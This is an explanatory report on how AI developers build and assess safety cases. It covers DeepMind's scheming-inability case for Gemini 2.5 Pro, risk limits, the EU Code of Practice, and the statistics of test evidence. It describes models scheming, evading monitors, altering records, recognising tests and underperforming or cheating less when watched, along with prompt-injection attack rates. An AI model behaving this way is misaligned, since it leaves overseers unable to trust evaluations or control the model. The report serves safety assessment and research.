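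Tolerable risk and required confidence are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance that M causes a catastrophe this year, and is 95 per cent confident that M meets this limit. If the developer is wrong, the chance might be 1 in 100. The overall chance of a catastrophe could then be as high as 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. This is about six times the limit, and most of it comes from the possibility that the safety case is mistaken. A strict limit therefore achieves little unless the developer also requires high confidence.

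### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), left several of these things open. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found it unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weak points, which made detailed criticism possible.

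The case claims that the model, as deployed, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Two premises support this:

1. To cause severe harm in this deployment, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and the ability to use that knowledge.
2. The model lacks the stealth, or it lacks the situational awareness.

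DeepMind based the premise about what a model would need on a comparison with human staff. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to match the most skilled employees at evading it.

DeepMind tested Gemini for the two abilities with five tasks on stealth and eleven on situational awareness. In one stealth task, the model had to spot a chance to do something forbidden, do it, and alter the records so that nobody noticed. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring program missed it. In nine of the eleven awareness tasks, the model had to realise that it could finish its work only by changing a configuration file. By DeepMind's scoring, Gemini fell short on both abilities. Barrett and colleagues thought these results only weakly supported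 the claim that Gemini would lack the abilities in real use.

Because of the "or" in the second premise, DeepMind has to establish only one inability. But the argument then depends heavily on the first premise. If a stealthy model could do severe harm without situational awareness, showing that Gemini lacks situational awareness isn't enough. Barrett and colleagues think one could, for example if somebody put the relevant facts about the company's systems in its prompt. They recommend that DeepMind argue for both inabilities.

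### What the claim left open

DeepMind's case does not define "severe harm". It gives persuasion, self-proliferation and cyberoffence as examples, but each of these activities could do a little damage or a great deal. In another 2025 paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". That includes human extinction but not a self-driving car crash. DeepMind said society should decide which harms in between count as severe.

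DeepMind has to say which harms its safety claim covers, even though it may be right that it has no authority to decide how much harm society should tolerate. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody can review the claim otherwise. They had to supply their own definition, based on New York's RAISE Act and a British government risk scale, which counts a single incident as severe if it causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. An incident that killed 200 people would meet this definition and exceed the figure of 50 in California's law, but it would fall short of the "thousands of deaths" that Clymer and colleagues use to define a catastrophe. The same safety case could therefore pass or fail depending on which definition a reader used.

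DeepMind also left the setting unclear. It said that its case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind staff or by anyone at Google. Google has about 185,000 employees, and some of them maintain software with billions of users, such as Chrome and Android. A coding mistake that reaches Android is much more dangerous than one made by a model that only helps researchers analyse experiments.

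DeepMind also did not specify the system. Barrett and colleagues listed eleven components that a realistic deployment might contain, including the model's memory, its tools, the software that assembles its prompts, the monitoring programs and the people who review its work. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model itself. The other components could make up for abilities that the model lacks. The model could gradually learn about the company's systems from a memory that persists between sessions, and software that splits a job into many small steps could hide a harmful plan among actions that each look harmless.

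DeepMind expected the case's conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months, but it named no measurable change that would end this period of validity sooner. A date alone is a poor guide because developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities that the case says the model lacks. For example, planning and understanding what other people believe make a model more useful, but would also help it to deceive.

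Finally, DeepMind did not make clear what decision the case supported. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the case, but DeepMind's later safety framework described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The review team thought of 14 possible purposes, from justifying a deployment to heading off regulation, and then applied the standards appropriate to a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant only to publish a research sketch, many of the criticisms concern a standard it was not trying to meet. Barrett and colleagues also accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field. DeepMind could have prevented the confusion about the case's purpose by stating its intended use in one sentence.

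The review also recommends that the organisation, rather than named employees, be the author of any safety case behind a deployment decision, because the organisation takes responsibility for the release. DeepMind's case appeared as a paper by nine researchers, so a reader can hold those nine to its conclusion, but it is less clear whether the company asserted it.

DeepMind had a small part in the review. Phuong clarified the intended top-level claim before the work began, and the company could comment on a draft. The safety case repeatedly limits its argument to harm through scheming, but its top-level claim has no such limit. Barrett and colleagues understood that the broad wording was deliberate, and that DeepMind assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

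### Whether severe harm requires stealth

If so, the case depends on how well ordinary oversight works. DeepMind stated as a premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labelled the support for this "threat modelling and examples". When Barrett and colleagues looked for that support, they found only a short paragraph that drew an analogy.

They also found counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. Nobody at either company was hiding anything, but people had access to a powerful system and the usual checks failed.

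Knight Capital's loss was not severe harm by the reviewers' definition, since it was less than half of $1 billion. The CrowdStrike case did meet the definition, and one counterexample is enough to refute the premise as DeepMind worded it. A developer that defined severe harm only by deaths could have excluded both cases.

DeepMind could reply that these were accidents, and that deliberate sabotage is harder. A saboteur has to find a change that will pass every check and still do the damage. That takes skill, but not necessarily the stealth of the most skilled humans. A model with the right access might need only one harmful change that a tired reviewer mistakes for a routine one. DeepMind itself listed reasons to doubt the comparison with employees, including that AI systems work faster than people and may produce more code than anyone can review. In its own tests, models swayed people's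 decisions without detection between 35 and 56 per cent of the time.

A model might cause severe harm without scheming. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent too much control over a live system. The agent changes some settings, the automated checks pass and a colleague approves the change. When traffic rises, Google Cloud fails for payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The agent needs coding ability for this, but not stealth or situational awareness, so it could happen even if DeepMind's tests were entirely accurate. DeepMind could narrow its claim to harm through scheming, which would be easier to defend, or keep the broad claim and add arguments about mistakes and excessive permissions.

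### Claims about the developer

Several statements in DeepMind's safety case are about something other than Gemini, and each needs its own criterion because testing the model cannot settle it. For example, DeepMind labelled its support for the premise about situational awareness "expert consensus", which is a claim about what experts think and how the company found that out. Other common claims of this kind are "elicitation was adequate", meaning that the testers tried hard enough to bring out everything the model can do, and "we know of no evidence that M does X".

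As support for "expert consensus", DeepMind cited two works on whether a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm. According to Barrett and colleagues, one supports the view that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness but does not specify how much. The other also discusses alignment failures that require none. DeepMind cited further works to show that researchers disagree about the level and type of awareness required. These sources show that experts take situational awareness seriously, but they don't show a consensus on DeepMind's premise.

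A criterion for a claim about the developer should specify whose judgement counts, what procedure they follow, how widely they search, and what happens to dissent. The figures in this table are only illustrations.

| Claim | Whose judgement counts | Procedure and search | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree that P. | Twenty researchers with published work on the question, chosen by someone outside the project | Each answers the same written question alone, and at least 17 must agree. | The developer publishes the reasons of those who disagree. |
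| Elicitation was adequate. | A second testing team that did not build the tests | It has two weeks and the same resources to improve the model's scores, and must fail to raise any by more than five points. | Any tester can record a method that nobody had time to try. |
| We know of no evidence that M does X. | Everyone who tested M or read its logs | Each replies by name to a written question, and two people search the incident records. | The developer attaches every report of possible evidence, with a reply. |

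If 17 of 20 experts agree, the developer may say so, but the experts could still be wrong about the model. The criterion for elicitation has a similar weakness, because a model that deliberately underperforms might fool both teams. Barrett and colleagues criticise DeepMind for taking no measures against such underperformance. Meeting the criterion shows that the testers made a serious effort, but the developer needs a further argument that this effort would have revealed the ability.

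If the claim is "we know of no evidence", the developer should also test how well its search finds evidence. Before the search begins, someone outside the search team could add 20 realistic but fictitious reports of M doing X to the incident records. If the searchers find only 12 of them, their failure to find any genuine reports is weak evidence that none exist.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that AI safety cases contain too few claims about the developer. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the case for its safety. Writers on AI safety cases have tended to start with a finished model and argue that tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues would add claims about earlier decisions, such as whether the developer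 removed information about weapons from the training data.

Barrett and colleagues hold that test results cannot justify deploying a system capable of severe harm without evidence about the organisation as well. The DeepMind case supports their view. Its test results concern a particular version of Gemini, and they apply to the version in use only if the company controls and records every change in between. The results are also worthless if a model with access to the testing software could tamper with it. But evidence about the organisation should supplement the tests, not replace them, because a developer could follow every procedure carefully and still produce a dangerous model.

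### Numerical limits

The most direct way to set the tolerable risk is to give a number. Clymer and colleagues use the example of a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and Buhl and colleagues give a limit of one in ten million per year. AIGI (2025), a group at the University of Oxford that studies AI governance, argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. It suggests sorting AI systems into tiers by the harm they can be expected to cause, with required precautions for each tier.

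Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people has an expected harm of one death, the same as an accident that is certain to kill one person. Many people would consider the risk of the larger accident worse, but a limit on expected harm cannot reflect that.

The method fails for the most extreme outcomes. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The expected harm would also be infinite, so no model could meet any limit. A developer can avoid this by setting a separate probability limit for each level of severity, for example 1 in 1,000 for incidents that kill more than 100 people and a far lower figure for anything that threatens humanity's survival.

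A limit can also be so strict that nobody can show a system meets it. According to Barrett and colleagues, engineers usually have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for conventional systems that could cause severe harm, and no known method can show a probability that low solely by testing a system from the outside. A developer that adopts such a limit for a language model will need other kinds of evidence or a less dangerous deployment.

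### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety regulation relies on the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The person responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that M will help someone carry out a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage this year. The expected loss is $10 million. A new monitoring program would halve the risk, cutting the expected loss by $5 million, but would cost $8 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the developer would probably still have to buy it, because $8 million is not grossly disproportionate to $5 million. The developer could refuse the program if it cost $500 million.

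ALARP is useful because it makes the developer look for further precautions and explain why it rejected each one. Feakins and colleagues describe a training method, tested by OpenAI and Apollo Research, that reduced the risk of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest the developer may accept what remains as residual risk. Under ALARP, it would first have to ask whether it could reasonably do more.

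But ALARP puts no upper limit on risk. In the cyberattack example, the developer could release M with a 1 in 200 chance of a billion-dollar attack, provided every further precaution cost far more than the reduction in risk was worth. It could also argue that lost revenue makes postponing the release too expensive, even though other people would suffer most of the damage from an attack.

ALARP doesn't seem to ease the problem of infinite severity, though Feakins and colleagues think it does. If preventing a catastrophe were worth an infinite amount, no cost would be disproportionate to even a tiny reduction in its probability, and the developer could never stop reducing it. ALARP works best below a fixed limit on probability, where it gives a developer a reason to keep reducing the risk after meeting the limit.

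### Comparison with a baseline

A developer can instead claim that M is no more dangerous than something people already accept. The baseline might be an earlier model, as when Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, or a human doing the same work. DeepMind's case used a human baseline, setting the required level of stealth by what a dangerous employee would need.

Comparing a new model's risk with an older model's is often easier than measuring its absolute risk, since the developer can give both models the same tasks. But if each new model may be up to 10 per cent riskier than the last, the tenth successor can be 2.6 times as risky as the original (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), even though each one passed its comparison. The developer should therefore compare every new model with one fixed baseline, and it needs separate evidence that the baseline's risk is acceptable.

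The comparison also has to allow for scale. Suppose M causes an outage once in every million changes it makes to a company's software, as often as a human engineer does. If M makes a thousand times as many changes, it will cause a thousand times as many outages. And because every copy of M has the same weights, a single flaw could make them all fail at once, whereas human engineers tend to make different mistakes.

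### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models. The Code's drafters assumed this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

A developer that signs the Code must set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, meaning roughly a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. It does this by defining measurable tiers based on what the model can do, though it may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must also explain and justify how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.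 It may go ahead with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

The criteria must include a safety margin. For example, if M would become too dangerous once it could complete four of five listed hacking tasks, the developer might treat two as the limit. The Code recommends a margin because the model may improve after the assessment, the testers may not have brought out its full ability, and attackers may get past the safeguards. Developers must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. Anthropic supplied evidence of this sort in February, when it raised its rating of its models' risk from "very low" to "low".

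AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the requirement to define tiers in advance, because companies would otherwise use their discretion around the time of release. But a developer can wait until two weeks before it puts the model on the market to confirm its framework, which contains the tiers, and by then it will probably have seen many of the test results. It can also update the framework later, though it must record what it changed and why.

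AI Frontiers also complains that developers usually compare test results with capability thresholds and don't estimate the actual risk. The Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". The Code also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so two developers could both comply even if one tolerated a hundred times as much risk as the other, as long as each had justified its criteria to the EU's AI Office.

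The Code is stricter about the other parts of a claim. The developer's report must describe the versions of the model, how people will use them, the assumptions behind the assessment, the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and how the developer decided to proceed. The Code also helps settle whose judgement counts. A developer satisfies the Code's rules on responsibility if, among other things, a board committee oversees the risks and an executive who does not run research or product development monitors them. Following all of this would have avoided most of the gaps in DeepMind's case, though it could still have left "severe harm" vague.

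### Whether the numbers are spurious

A common objection to numerical limits is that nobody knows the probabilities. Aviation has crash statistics, but no AI model has caused the kind of catastrophe these safety cases concern, so a figure such as "3 in 10,000" would be a guess that looks like a measurement. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for systems as unpredictable as language models. Barrett and colleagues graded the strength of DeepMind's evidence only in words, such as "weak confirmation". They explained that any numbers would have been highly subjective, that the pieces of evidence overlapped, and that the real disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing.

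This is a good objection to precise estimates of risk, which can be wrong about the world, but a much weaker one to limits, which state how much risk someone is willing to accept. A developer can decide not to tolerate more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a given harm even if it is very unsure what the chance is, just as a council can set a speed limit before anyone has measured the traffic. Barrett and colleagues declined to put numbers on the evidence, but they recommend that developers state a maximum tolerable probability of harm for each deployment period.

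A board that releases M has accepted some chance of harm, even if it has not put a number on it. Asking each member for a number, even a rough one, would show whether they mean the same thing by "low".

A developer could still abuse the method by adjusting its estimates until the total is just under the limit. It should set the limit first, have people with no stake in the release make the estimates, and publish ranges with the reasoning behind them. If the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and the limit is 1 in 1,000, the developer has not shown that M meets the limit.

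### A worked example

Recall the developer that wants to offer M on its website and worries that an untrained user could shut down a hospital's network. Its first draft says "M is safe". A specified version might read:

> From 1 March to 31 August, M version 2.1, with web search and a tool for running code, will be available to the public on our website. The chance that it enables anyone without technical training to shut down a hospital's network for 24 hours or more during this period is below 1 in 1,000.

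The developer adds that the claim supports only the website release, not publishing M's weights or selling access to other companies. The claim rests on the assumptions that nobody steals the weights and that hospitals' defences do not get worse. It lapses early if either assumption fails, or if the developer changes M or its tools.

The safety case has the same three supporting claims as before: the five listed tasks cover every route, M cannot do any of them, and it will still be unable to on 31 August. Together they rule out the shutdown. If at least one is false, the developer puts the chance that an untrained person actually succeeds within six months at no more than 1 in 100, because few people try and most hospitals would recover within a day. So

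chance of harm ≤ 0.01 × (chance that at least one supporting claim is false).

The chance of harm is therefore below 1 in 1,000 if the chance that at least one of the three claims is false is below 10 per cent, so the developer must be more than 90 per cent confident that all three are true. The chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false, so it is enough for that sum to be below 10 per cent. Three named assessors from outside the product team each estimate these separate chances independently, and the developer uses the highest estimate for each claim.

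Before testing starts, the developer also writes down what would count as passing or failing.

| Claim | Passes if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The five tasks cover every route. | An outside red team spends six weeks looking and finds no other route. | The team finds a route that needs none of the five tasks. |
| M cannot do any of the five tasks. | Version 2.1, with its tools and after extra training, fails all 300 attempts at each task. | M completes any task once, and a second tester confirms it. |
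| M will still be unable to do them on 31 August. | M also fails with the best outside software and with improved software that the testers spend a month building. | M completes any task with either kind of software. |
| Elicitation was adequate. | A second team cannot raise M's score on the separate steps of any task by more than five points in two weeks. | The second team raises a score by more than five points. |
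| We know of no evidence that M can do any of the tasks. | All 40 people who tested M or read its logs have replied, and the search found at least 19 of 20 planted reports. | Anyone reports a success that nobody has explained. |

Some results will be neither a pass nor a fail. For example, if only 35 of the 40 people reply, nobody has shown that M can do the tasks, but the developer has not met its criterion either. Because the developer has the burden of proof, it cannot release M based on this claim until the other five have answered.

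Suppose that M passes every test, and the assessors' highest estimates are a 4 per cent chance that the list of tasks is incomplete, 2 per cent that M can already do one of them and 3 per cent that it will be able to by 31 August. The total is 9 per cent, so the chance of harm is at most 9 in 10,000 and the claim narrowly passes. Unlike a verdict of "low risk", the calculation shows that the claim is weakest in its estimate of the chance that someone succeeds. If that chance were 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 100, the result would be 18 in 10,000 and the claim would fail. The developer should therefore look hard for evidence about how often untrained people attack hospitals and how quickly the hospitals recover.

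Even a clear pass would not establish that M is safe, because the claim covers only one harm by one kind of user. The developer would need similar claims about trained attackers, weapons, sabotage by M and any other harm it considers serious. If it made ten such claims and each harm had a chance just below 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one occurring could be almost 1 in 100, so the developer also needs a limit on the combined chance.

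## From test results to a degree of confidence

In the hospital example, an assessor put the chance that M can already do one of the five tasks at 2 per cent. M's clean test record could also justify a figure of half a per cent or 5 per cent, depending on how likely a dangerous model was to produce such a record.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose an assessor thinks, before any testing, that there is a 10 per cent chance that M has a dangerous capability. M passes the test if it shows no sign of the capability. A model without the capability passes 95 per cent of the time, and the other 5 per cent are false alarms. The assessor also needs to know how often a model with the capability would pass. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

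likelihood ratio of a pass = P(pass | capability absent) ÷ P(pass | capability present)

Her odds before the test are 9 to 1 that the capability is absent, and after a pass she multiplies them by this ratio. If a capable model passes 5 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, and her odds become 171 to 1. If a capable model passes half the time, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, and her odds become about 17 to 1.

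| | Strong test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| How often a capable model passes | 5% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 19 | 1.9 |
| Chance that M is capable, after a pass | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Chance that M is capable, after a fail | 68% | 53% |

The two tests differ much less when M fails. Even the weak test then raises the assessor's estimate from 10 per cent to 53 per cent, because incapable models rarely fail it. A developer can therefore learn a lot when a model fails a weak test, even though it would learn very little from a pass.

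Weak elicitation is one reason a capable model might pass. For example, testers who gave Claude Opus 4.6 only Anthropic's standard scaffold would have underestimated how well it can speed up code.

Developers rarely publish how often their tests miss a capable model, though they could estimate it. For example, a developer could train a copy of M to have the capability, give it to testers who don't know this, and count how often it passes. Readers who disagree about the prior could still use the same likelihood ratio. If M passed a strong test, one reader's probability that it has the capability might fall from 30 per cent to 2.2 per cent, and another's from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent.

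### Models that recognise tests

A capable model can also pass because it recognises the test and hides what it can do. Suppose the strong test catches 95 per cent of capable models that try their best, but a capable model notices the test 80 per cent of the time and deliberately underperforms half of those times. It then passes 43 per cent of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05), and a pass leaves a 4.8 per cent chance that M is capable. If the model underperforms only a tenth of the times it notices, that chance is 1.5 per cent. The assessor therefore needs to know how often models recognise tests and how often they underperform when they do.

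Several researchers have measured how well models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors. A similar benchmark from 2025 found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for records in which the model worked with tools. Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly.

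Models also mention tests without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20 per cent of cases early in its training and 80 per cent later. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier models. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5 per cent of turns the model showed internal signs of suspecting a test but did not mention it. It mentioned a test in only 1.1 per cent of turns.

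How often models treat an exercise as a test depends heavily on the task, so a developer can't use a rate from somebody else's benchmark. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the exercise as a test less than 5 per cent of the time in every condition.

The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found only a weak link between detecting a test and acting differently, though it studied this effect in depth in just one model. But Anthropic said that suppressing the internal signals of test recognition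 in Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere (quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*).

A newer model may be more sensitive to being told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (November 2026), reports an experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57 per cent of runs without that statement and 53 per cent with it. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

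A model that recognises it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. But they respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test, and many had misunderstood its purpose. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers cautioned that they had matched test cases to real ones only approximately. The result still suggests that, as models get better at guessing this test's purpose,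 it could overstate how often they respect warnings in real work.

Running more tests doesn't solve the problem if a model hides its abilities consistently. Suppose there is a 10 per cent prior chance that M is capable, and a 10 per cent chance that M, if capable, would underperform in every test. Then no number of passed tests can bring the chance that M is capable below about 1.1 per cent. A developer that needs a lower figure must find evidence that doesn't depend on M's cooperation, such as signs in its internal activity. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

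### Counting trials without a failure

Developers often rely on a long run of trials in which nothing went wrong. If p is the chance that M does the dangerous thing in any one trial, the chance that it never does so in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if M gets through n trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

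The hospital developer planned 300 attempts at each task. If M never completes a task in 300 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. At that rate, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to lower it to 1 in a million.

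Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a clean run this long would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that the assessor should be 95 per cent sure the rate is below the limit. To work out how sure she should be, she also needs a prior. If she began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, she would end up 95 per cent sure of almost the same limit, but she may have good reasons to start with a different prior.

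The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that M has the same chance of failing in each. Three hundred rewordings of one prompt may amount to little more than a single trial. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, the scorers catch every failure, and nobody changes M afterwards. A few days after release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

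Adversarial use breaks these assumptions because attackers choose their prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gets past M's safeguards. A tester who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 74 per cent chance of finding nothing, and would then conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. That is true for random prompts, but an attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse it and post it online, and the failure rate for everyone who copies it is close to 100 per cent.

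Attackers can also keep trying. OpenAI reported that Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of attacks in one test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. If each attack independently had a 0.21 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In another evaluation, OpenAI allowed for this by giving the attacker a limited number of attempts and counting the defence as successful only if it held every time.

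A developer can still use the 3/n rule against attackers by counting attackers instead of prompts. If 30 independent teams, as skilled as the attackers the developer worries about, each spend two weeks on M and all fail, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 10 per cent of such teams would succeed. This limit sounds much worse than 1 in 1,000, but it is more useful because it applies to an attacker's whole effort rather than to a single prompt.

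### Assurance 2.0

A safety case usually rests on many premises, so the developer also has to combine its confidence in each. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a method for this called Assurance 2.0. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied it to an inability case about cyberattacks.

The details of this safety case are invented. Its top-level claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This rests on two further claims, that the system wouldn't help attackers with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer relies on monitoring to support the second claim. It claims that it would take the system offline within seven days of a new type of attack: one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case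 and one to shut the system down. The developer also assumes that no novel attack will do more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection, because none has in the past.

The first stage of Assurance 2.0 is to check that the argument is logically sound. Every deductive step must be valid, and the evidence for each of the lowest claims must be strong enough to justify treating the claim as true. For example, the three periods add up to seven days only if there are no delays between them, so the developer has to state the absence of delays as a separate side-claim, which shows reviewers where the argument might fail. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues started from because it supported the claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument. Barrett and colleagues' expanded version supplies an argument, though they don't claim it is strong.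 The premise about damage looks especially weak, since past attackers did not have help from the AI system being assessed.

In the second stage, people look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw for a long time before anyone notices, which casts doubt on a claim of detection within a day. The developer may have rehearsed an emergency shutdown, but its executives might hesitate to order a real one because they would lose revenue. Assurance 2.0 treats a claim with an unresolved defeater as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, so one open question about the shutdown drill is enough to suspend the top-level claim. A defeater is resolved when someone refutes it or the developer formally accepts it as a remaining risk.

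The third stage is to assess the doubts that remain. Barrett and colleagues ran into a difficulty that may affect many AI safety cases. If monitoring might not detect a novel attack, the developer has to estimate how likely and how harmful an undetected one would be. But the developer was relying on monitoring because it couldn't foresee such attacks. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand an attack that gets through.

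### Measuring how much the evidence contributed

A high credence doesn't show that the evidence was good, because the assessor may have started with a high credence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend confirmation measures, which compare her credence in a claim C before and after she sees the evidence E. Barrett and colleagues give two examples:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) ÷ P(C)]

Eells(C, E) = P(C | E) − P(C)

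Suppose C is the claim that M lacks a dangerous capability. A cautious assessor starts 90 per cent sure of C, gives M the strong test from the table above and ends up 99.4 per cent sure. An optimist starts 99 per cent sure, gives M the weak test and ends up 99.5 per cent sure. Their final credences are almost the same, but the Eells measure is 0.094 for the cautious assessor and only 0.005 for the optimist, whose confidence comes almost entirely from what she believed before the test.

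When the prior is 99 per cent, even a perfect test can raise confidence by only one percentage point, so the test looks unimportant on the Eells measure. The likelihood ratio is a better guide to the test's quality because it doesn't depend on the prior. Bloomfield and Rushby don't specify how high either measure must be for the evidence to be strong enough, so developers have to set the threshold themselves.

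A second piece of evidence adds most when, even given the first piece, we would be surprised to see it if the claim were false. In the cyber case, the developer might look for signs of new attacks in criminals' chat groups and in reports from companies' security teams. Having both sources is much better than having only one if each tends to reveal attacks that the other misses, but the second adds little if the security teams get most of their reports from the same chat groups.

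### Asking language models for the probabilities

To get the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They lacked access to human experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, instructed to play roles such as economist or policy analyst. They first tested this method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the end of the model's training data. The method's estimates were better calibrated than the site's human forecasts on these questions.

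They then asked the panel about eight possible defeaters of the cyber case. The panel judged seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent likely to be sustained. It put the eighth, that a model might scheme to get round extra training, at 19 per cent. Repeated runs usually gave answers within a few percentage points of each other.

This makes the estimates reproducible, which Barrett and colleagues consider a major advantage, but it doesn't make them accurate. Fifty copies of one model share the same blind spots, as do fifteen employees who have all watched the same demonstration. Seven of the eight answers were also so close together that they hardly help a developer decide which doubt to investigate first. For now, Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts, perhaps with AI assistance.

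### How small doubts add up

Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to calculate confidence in the top-level claim from the probabilities of the premises. In the product method, the assessor multiplies the probabilities of all the premises, which is correct only if the premises are independent. In the sum of doubts method, she adds up the chance that each premise is false and subtracts the total from 1. The hospital developer used this second method to combine its assessors' estimates. It doesn't require independence, although Barrett and colleagues list that as an assumption of both methods. The result is a lower limit on confidence, however the premises are related.

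Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on the claim that the developer would take the system offline within seven days. This part of the case consists of three claims supported by evidence and four side-claims. For illustration, they assigned confidences of 60, 90 and 80 per cent to the claims about detection, revision and shutdown. With the side-claims included, overall confidence was about 20 per cent by the product method and zero by the sum of doubts.

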